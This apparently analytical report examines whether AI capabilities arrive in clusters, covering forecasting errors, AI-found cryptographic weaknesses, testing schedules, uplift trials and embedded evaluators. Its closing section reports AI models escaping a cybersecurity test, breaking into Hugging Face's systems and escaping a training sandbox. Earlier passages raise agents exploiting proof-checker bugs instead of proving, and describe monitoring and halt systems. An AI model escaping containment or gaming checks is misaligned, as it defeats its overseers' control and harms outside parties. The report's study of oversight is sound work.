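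The September proof also took a very large amount of computing. About 100 agents had solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, where about 10,000 ran at once. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, that would be 880,000 agent-hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The date of the proof therefore reflects OpenAI's decision to spend that money in the first week of September, as well as the model's ability.

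Effort also partly explains the factoring records. The previous record had stood for six years, and the next two came 16 days apart from engineers at two AI companies. Each had an AI agent and idle machines, and the second also had a new record to beat. The ciphers were an overhang in Dafoe's sense. Anyone with a capable model and a few spare hours could try a large stock of unsolved messages, so a single improvement in AI could lead to dozens of solutions within weeks.

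More searching also explains some of the rise in disclosed software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the 21 organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June as in any month before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's usage credits had made it cheaper to look for them. But flaws also turned up in the small, specialised field of programs that check proofs. Breitner (2026), a developer of Lean, recalls a short spike of bugs in these programs in *Riemann con leche*, and attributes it to AI models that had become very good at finding such bugs. Lean developers had their own reason to look harder, because they worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof.

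Announcements can cluster for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Alpöge released the Riemann proof and the new Navier–Stokes proof on the same day, and said the timing was subject to a constraint discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil responded within hours by posting a rival 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, he added that people using AI models had found problems in the draft.

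Press attention influenced the choice of results in the table more than it influenced the research. The Riemann hypothesis is in the table because it is famous, but most such lists would omit *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), an AI-assisted paper from the same month on finding routes through networks. As AI results become routine, a list based on news coverage will omit more of them and could give the false impression that progress has slowed.

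### Abilities that did not keep up

Nearly everything in the table is easy to check. Anyone can multiply two primes to confirm a factoring record, and a solved cipher produces readable text. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that many of the exciting recent results in mathematics come with proofs that a machine can check. Training with automatic rewards also favours tasks that are easy to check.

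In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast the effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

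The table fits their argument but is weak evidence for it, because only checkable successes produce dated announcements. If a model became much better at advising a government or choosing a research project, nobody would publish a proof of it on a particular day. Cases where researchers measured an ability and found it lacking are better evidence.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. Someone who can't learn from a failed attempt would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics. In July, Epoch AI found little evidence that models improved with repeated play. But it ran this test before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the result doesn't show whether models became better at learning during the autumn.

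Controlling a body is another possible breakthrough. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. The same model had just helped to settle a decades-old question about algorithms, so its abilities were clearly uneven. The robot result would count as a breakthrough if earlier models had succeeded in only a few attempts, but a single score doesn't show how quickly models improved.

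*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Profits depend on how companies reorganise their work, and Helpman and Trajtenberg's model of general-purpose technologies would predict a delay in profits even if every capability had jumped at once. The survey supports Kapoor and colleagues' claim that AI's effects arrive slowly, but it can't show whether open-ended capabilities are lagging.

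Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody has tracked enough open-ended skills through 2026 to say whether the gap between them and checkable skills is growing, though METR's graders did see improvement in designing new tests for AI systems. The evidence favours a cluster among checkable skills, where one or two large improvements in general models led to advances in mathematics, physics, algorithms and code within months. It gives little reason to expect that laboratory work or strategic judgment jumped at the same time.

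### How much warning the cryptography findings gave

Cryptography depends on mathematics, so better mathematicians should be better at breaking it. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models “in recent months”, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public.

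The first public sign had come on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the discoveries of weaknesses in HAWK and reduced AES as substantial research advances that affected no system in use. On 27 August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The two RSA records followed in September.

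On 2 December, 127 days after Anthropic's July post, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). The agency referred to discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect some systems currently in use (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). These operators already had a deadline of 1 January under the agency's existing schedule (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

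The amount of warning therefore varied widely between groups. Anthropic and OpenAI knew as soon as their researchers found the weaknesses, and they told the government promptly. A specialist who read the July post had about four months' notice that AI was becoming good at this kind of work, but didn't know which systems would be affected. A hospital or bank that waited for official advice got its first notice in December.

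Nobody outside the two companies and the government can calculate the full warning time, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The end of the warning period is even harder to date, since it depends on when an attacker finds the same weaknesses. The two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too.

DeepSeek's response to o1 gives a rough idea of the risk. It released a comparable model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. If another group took that long from the December statement to find the weaknesses, it would have them by mid-April 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A system migrated at the end of June would be exposed for about 11 weeks. Attackers might need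 longer than DeepSeek did because they have no product to study, or less time because the companies made their discoveries well before announcing them.

Several warnings also arrived in the same week, which made each harder to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Two days later the NSA told people to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, while a separate official statement said there was no “immediate and widespread threat”.

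Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Officials had to explain in the joint statement that the weaknesses in current systems had nothing to do with the attack announced on 30 November. If the two findings had come six months apart, officials could have explained each one separately.

The timing was lucky in one respect. Willison (2026) quotes Green's remark in July that there “could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis”, because the move to post-quantum methods had already begun. Governments and companies had prepared those methods to defend against quantum computers, but they also protect against the weaknesses that AI found. NIST, the American standards agency, had taken about eight years to choose and publish the first of these methods. If AI had found the weaknesses before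 that work began, even unlimited spending could not have completed a migration by the middle of 2027.

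## Whether forecasters were surprised on many fronts at once

Organisers of a forecasting survey choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, whereas a list of breakthroughs is compiled afterwards. The survey also records what people expected, so one can check whether AI exceeded expectations on several skills in the same period.

### How one misjudgement becomes many

Suppose a forecaster names, for each of ten benchmarks, a score that models have only a 10% chance of beating (the 90th percentile). If the forecaster is well calibrated and the errors are independent, models will beat one of the ten scores on average. They will beat six or more in only about one of every 7,000 such sets of forecasts.

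Now suppose all ten scores depend partly on how fast training methods improve, and there is a 10% chance that the forecaster has badly underestimated that speed. Each score has a 64% chance of exceeding its 90th percentile forecast if the forecaster has made that mistake, and a 4% chance otherwise. The forecasts are still individually calibrated, because 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 4% = 10%. But the chance of six or more surprises is now about 1 in 14.

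When several AI skills surprise forecasters at once, this suggests that the skills share a cause, but doesn't prove it. Forecasters who are too cautious about AI in general would be surprised in the same way. The surprises also don't have to come from a sudden jump, because steady progress that everyone underestimates would beat every forecast too. It helps to check what else the same forecasters got wrong, and whether more optimistic forecasters were also surprised.

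### Mathematics came three years early

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of difficult high-school problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. It reached 50.3% by June 2022, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and models scored 68%.

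Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty people could express, but one forecaster thought the MATH result would very probably have been a surprise anyway. But models improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool them.

The surprise didn't last. In July 2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that AI experts in a separate tournament also predicted that year's scores fairly well.

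That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to be settled. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what AI went on to achieve:

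| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' numbers imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening if they were independent, but the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest number in the column, if one cause drove them all. A common cause is much more plausible, because language models produced all four results.

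The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. This hints that the shared cause they missed was probably better methods or data, rather than faster growth in compute.

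### Experts who expected the old pace

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in mid-2025 and collects new forecasts every month. It includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved five of 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

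In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest tasks that models would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

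Time horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and about every four months afterwards. Starting from 1.5 hours, the older rate gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median forecast. The newer rate gives 6.4 hours. The match may be a coincidence, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes making a similar mistake. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was unsure whether the faster pace would last and so often forecast a value halfway between the two trends, which meant that one doubt lowered forecasts for several skills.

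Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That averages about 4% a year, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came within about a year of the forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

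AI revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. Its superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The panel was therefore wrong about mathematics, programming and AI revenue at the same time, though most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

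### A crowd that expected faster progress

LEAP's errors would be stronger evidence of a shared cause if optimists had made them too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Some respondents gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome four times in five.

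| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
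| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark errors were not all in the same direction. The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and the forecast intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average. Part of the error on Cybench arose because many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, not because they misjudged AI's ability.

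The timing of the survey also helped these forecasters. While it was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

LEAP's panellists had seen the same models, but most of them forecast a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than Todd, who forecast 32%. The survey's respondents had expected 40% a year earlier. The panel's caution therefore explains part of its run of surprises, which makes LEAP's record weaker evidence of a shared cause than it first appears.

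Several of OpenAI's risk ratings rose together in 2025. The company's safety framework at the time rated dangers as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise during the year, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. Based on these forecasts, the chance of that happening was about 12% if the increases were independent and up to 30% if they were fully dependent. Three ratings in one year are too few to tell which assumption is closer, but anyone who planned for only one or two increases had to deal with more than they planned for.

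An even more optimistic forecast overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI that takes over AI research within two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

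The AI Futures Project and AI Digest are also running a survey for 2026, but its questions don't close until the end of the year. Some individual forecasts have already failed. In January, Cotra expected the 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March that seemed clearly too cautious. By the summer, so did a forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* found the mathematics case more ambiguous on a closer look.

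Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who raised their expectations after two models performed well above them. Claude Opus 4.6 then beat the new expectations too. Such repeated surprises suggest that the shared cause was still speeding up, or that the forecaster hadn't adjusted enough after the first surprise.

### Detecting a change of pace

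If many skills depend on a common factor, researchers can watch that factor for a change in speed instead of waiting for each forecast to fail. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which capabilities sped up on a known date. Their method fits two straight lines that meet where the trend changes, and raises an alarm if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

With moderate noise, the method reliably detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was eight times as large. It was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did, so a broad acceleration is easier to spot than a narrow one. The size of the speed-up made little difference.

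The method's main weakness is false alarms. When progress hadn't sped up, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose the pace really doubles in 10 out of 100 periods, and the method catches every case. It would also raise about 34 false alarms, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

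On the real record, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the alarm threshold of 2, so the largest known speed-up in AI did not trigger an alarm. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may be gradual, whereas the method looks for a single break.

Even a correct alarm could come too late for some capabilities. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, models would gain 7 points in the three months before anyone noticed. If capability thresholds were 3 points apart, models would cross at least two in that time.

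### Milestones that many capabilities depend on

An alarm of that kind reacts to gains that have already happened. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) look for earlier signs, which they call canaries. These are milestones that make many later capabilities possible.

To find a canary, researchers first ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some important event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts what they know from daily work, such as the limits of their methods, and turning each limit into a milestone. The experts then draw an arrow from each milestone to those it helps bring about. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, or those that lie on the only route to something significant.

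As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone took the limits that 25 experts had named in interviews and drew the arrows themselves. They tentatively identified three canaries for AI that performs at an average adult's level on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work:

- representing concepts separately, so that a system can recombine them, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning
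- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned
- recognising things that it can't see directly, such as another person's intentions

Language models have since become very good at grammar and mathematics, but nobody knows when they learned to represent concepts separately. A canary has to be measurable to be useful, and flexible memory looks more promising because Epoch AI's board-game test already measures something close to it. If the map is right, a sharp improvement on that test would be a reason to expect progress in jobs that people learn by doing.

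Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the maps will be uncertain and that a canary may give little notice, because progress on later milestones could be very rapid. This problem is especially serious for clusters, because if the canary is a shared bottleneck, the same model may reach both the canary and everything that depends on it. Canaries give the most notice when capabilities depend on one another but arrive in sequence.

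They would also produce false alarms, as Howe's internal warning sign did in models that could never learn to copy. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms, since they think it is better to watch a few milestones unnecessarily than to miss an important one. Another risk is that a good map of which capabilities make others possible would help developers decide what to build next.

### Forecasting capabilities jointly

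A list of separate dates hides whether capabilities are likely to come together. To show this, a forecaster can start with a few possible speeds of general progress, give each a probability, and then estimate the chance of each capability at each speed. Here is an invented forecast for three capabilities by the end of 2027:

| General progress | Chance of this pace | Hacking industrial controllers | Designing novel weapons | Automating AI research |
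|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Stays on trend | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubles in speed | 20% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Overall | | 49% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

To find the chance that all three capabilities arrive, the forecaster should multiply within each row first, then weight the results by the chance of each pace. This gives 11%, nearly all of it from the bottom row, whereas multiplying the three overall figures gives about 3%. The chance that none arrives is also higher, at 38% rather than 28%. A government that saw only the overall figures would underestimate both probabilities.

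The same table can be used to revise a forecast. If hacking arrives first, the chance that progress has doubled in speed rises from 20% to 37%, and the chance of novel weapons from 25.5% to about 37%. This still assumes that the capabilities are unrelated once the pace is known. Two skills as close as coding and hacking would need a further adjustment.

Averaging a panel's forecasts separately for each capability can also understate the chance that capabilities arrive together. Suppose half the experts give each of two capabilities an 80% chance, the other half give each 20%, and all treat the two as independent. The average is 50% for each capability, which suggests a 25% chance of both. But the first group's forecasts imply a 64% chance of both and the second group's imply 4%, an average of 34%. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the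 total variation in LEAP's forecasts, so averaging each question separately could discard a lot of information about clusters.

Forecasters also need to know which results should change their minds. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. Their medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, respectively, when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Beating humans at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have been weak evidence, because many already expected it. Models did pass the human level on RE-Bench in 2025, so anyone who had chosen that as a warning sign would have reacted to a result that was likely at almost any pace of progress.

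The number of conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") grows quickly with the number of capabilities. Ten capabilities make 90 ordered pairs, far too many for a team of superforecasters that spends weeks on each problem. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the tasks where their ability is still uncertain.

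### Harder beforehand, easier afterwards

A common factor makes forecasting harder before the first results arrive. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts, each with a typical error of 1. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the average of the ten has a typical error of about 0.32. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.74, and asking more questions reduces the average's error much less.

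Once some results are known, the common factor helps forecasters predict the rest. With the same correlation, knowing five outcomes would reduce the typical error on a sixth by about a quarter, whereas with independent errors it wouldn't reduce it. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts fits this, as does Todd's experience of becoming more accurate after accepting the faster trend at the end of 2025.

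Simple trend lines have done well for the same reason. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the participants' combined median beat an algorithm that extended past trends, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to their general index up to September 2024, the least favourable moment because reasoning models were about to appear. The line only slightly underestimated the index over the following year.

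That result depends on which models the line includes. GPT-5 was 11.6 points above Epoch AI's later trend for non-reasoning models alone, which is nearly two years of progress at the old rate. A trend in the common factor predicts many skills well until the factor's rate of improvement changes, which makes the predictions for all of those skills wrong at the same time.

The advantage is also limited to capabilities. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people predicted technical progress well by taking trend lines seriously, but that politics and the economy, which increasingly determine how AI will go, are much harder to predict. It may therefore be easier to forecast when a model will first gain a dangerous skill than when a criminal group will be able to use it, because the second date also depends on what companies release and what governments restrict.

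## How testing schedules and response times compare with the pace of gains

A forecast can put people on alert, but finding out whether a model has a dangerous skill still requires testing it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of tests in early August raised the possibility that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI announced this on 7 August and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Those 27 days gave OpenAI enough time to strengthen Astra's safeguards, but most other responses to AI take much longer.

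### What prompts a new test

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval between rounds of tests. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes finishing one round three days late while staff refined their elicitation, the techniques that get a model to show its full ability. The company then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. A longer interval can reduce the risk that a hurried test misses a capability, but it can also delay the capability's discovery.

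At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises by 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. If capability thresholds were 3 points apart, as in the earlier example, quarterly tests would usually find one newly crossed threshold and half-yearly tests would find two.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Each report may describe the risks as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest information can be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. The rule for internal models is useful because it can apply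 before a release. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches its decision, so a slow assessment delays the analysis.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level of danger needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Testing a finished model would therefore be too late for a Critical capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

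OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with European and Californian rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI reviews its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also update a report if the model's capabilities change materially. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets each developer choose when to run lighter tests between full assessments, for example after using a certain amount of training compute.

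In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts an improvement in methods as if it were extra computing power. If each year actual compute grows fivefold and methods become two to six times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold in six to nine months.

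Measuring compute is a poor way to detect a change like the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training added little compute but brought a large gain in mathematics and science. Effective compute would reflect that gain only after someone had measured it, and the tests are meant to provide that measurement.

A forecast can prompt preparation before there is a model to test. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported on 10 December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High risk for cybersecurity the following February, so it had about two months' notice. About six months after that, it could no longer rule out a Critical risk.

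### How much room to leave below a threshold

A model that passes a test today might cross the threshold before the next one. To prevent this, a developer can act while the model is still some distance below:

margin = pace of gains × time between tests + largest likely jump

If progress were steady, a developer that tested every six months would need a margin of 7 points on the ECI's scale. Allowing for a jump equal to seven months of progress, like Claude Mythos Preview's in cyber skills, would add about 8 points. The total of 15 points is over a year of progress, so a developer with this margin would usually add safeguards about a year before they were necessary. Testing every three months would reduce the margin only to about 12 points, because the allowance for a jump would stay the same.

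Anthropic once tried to use a margin of this kind. Its original policy called for tests that could show a model would stay below a threshold even with six times the effective compute. But Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later. If several capabilities can jump together, past observations will be least reliable during those jumps, so that is when Anthropic will most need numerical predictions.

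The current policy has no such number and instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. The EU's code calls for a safety margin but doesn't fix its size. OpenAI in effect gave itself a margin by putting stricter controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level.

Anthropic was similarly unsure in February whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Under the current policy, a model can cross the research threshold if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, though uncertain, is close to a doubling.

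The threshold for automated AI research matters more for clustering than the others. Anthropic warns that such research alone could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

### Trials with people take months

Testing whether a model can find a software flaw may take days, but it takes much longer to test whether the model helps people do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this help harmful capability uplift and measure it as a ratio:

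uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If novices score 20 out of 100 on a task with a search engine and 50 when they also have the model, the uplift is 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people without AI, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people contributed anything or just copied the model's answer.

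Such a study can take months to plan, run and analyse. A new reasoning model has taken the ECI record about every seven weeks, so two or three more would take it during a four-month trial.

Many trials have also been too small. One that Vaccaro and colleagues list had only eight people per group. A trial of that size has a 95% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about two standard deviations or more, which is very large. Finding no significant effect in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger trials because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm.

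To avoid repeating these trials for every model, they propose predicting the results from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = weight 1 × benchmark 1 + weight 2 × benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights from older models that have both benchmark scores and trial results. They could then predict a new model's uplift as soon as they had its benchmark scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift passed a set limit. The benchmarks would depend on the danger. For biological weapons, researchers might combine scores for graduate-level biology with scores for how reliably a model follows instructions. For hacking, they might use general coding and exploit-writing tests.

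The method works only if benchmark scores are strongly correlated with uplift. Suppose uplift averages 3 across models with a standard deviation of 1, and researchers run a trial whenever they predict uplift of at least 4.5. With a correlation of 0.9, a model would prompt a trial if its benchmark score were 1.7 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.25, the score would have to be six standard deviations above average, which would practically never happen. Yet about 7% of models would provide uplift above 4.5, so the method would miss almost all of them and people would be falsely reassured.

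Another weakness is that researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a safe substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the substitute and uplift on the dangerous task. A correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task. They also suggest elsewhere that a substitute should explain more than 25%, which requires a correlation above 0.5. The stricter standard seems the minimum for deciding whether to release a model. If benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 with the substitute, and the substitute had a correlation of 0.25 with the dangerous task, the correlation between benchmarks and the dangerous task would be only 0.2, unless benchmarks also predicted the dangerous task in some other way.

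Very few results are available so far for estimating the weights. On a virus-reconstruction task, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A weighted sum of almost any two benchmarks, plus a constant, would fit those three numbers perfectly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with viruses. The results also vary between trials. On plans for acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 in the trial it published with the model, but only 1.5 in a later trial.

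Benchmark scores share a common factor, so a few of them may contain most of the available information. But when all the scores rise together, a regression can't easily identify which skill makes people more dangerous. If a new training method then improves mathematics and coding far more than practical biology, the old weights could predict uplift incorrectly. Predictions of uplift are therefore most likely to fail after a change of training method, when several capabilities may have jumped at once. For now, they seem better suited to deciding which human trial to run first than to replacing trials.

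### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can lose time waiting for access, or test a weaker version than the one already in use, as some did with Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared their position to that of resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

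OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators with this access may be able to test versions of a model between releases. They could then detect a capability sooner and check whether skills released together had also developed together. However, the public learns of a finding only when the evaluators publish it, so a requested delay in publication could cancel some of the time saved.

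METR also works at both companies. If several developers reached a dangerous capability in the same month, they might need its specialists at the same time. Other organisations could do some of the work, but they would need to be familiar with the developers' systems beforehand.

### Stopping a model is quick, changing the world around it is not

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Reaching that decision takes longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong. A response could therefore take about an hour.

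Restarting safely takes much longer. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another research model found a way out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the safeguards that followed the escape.

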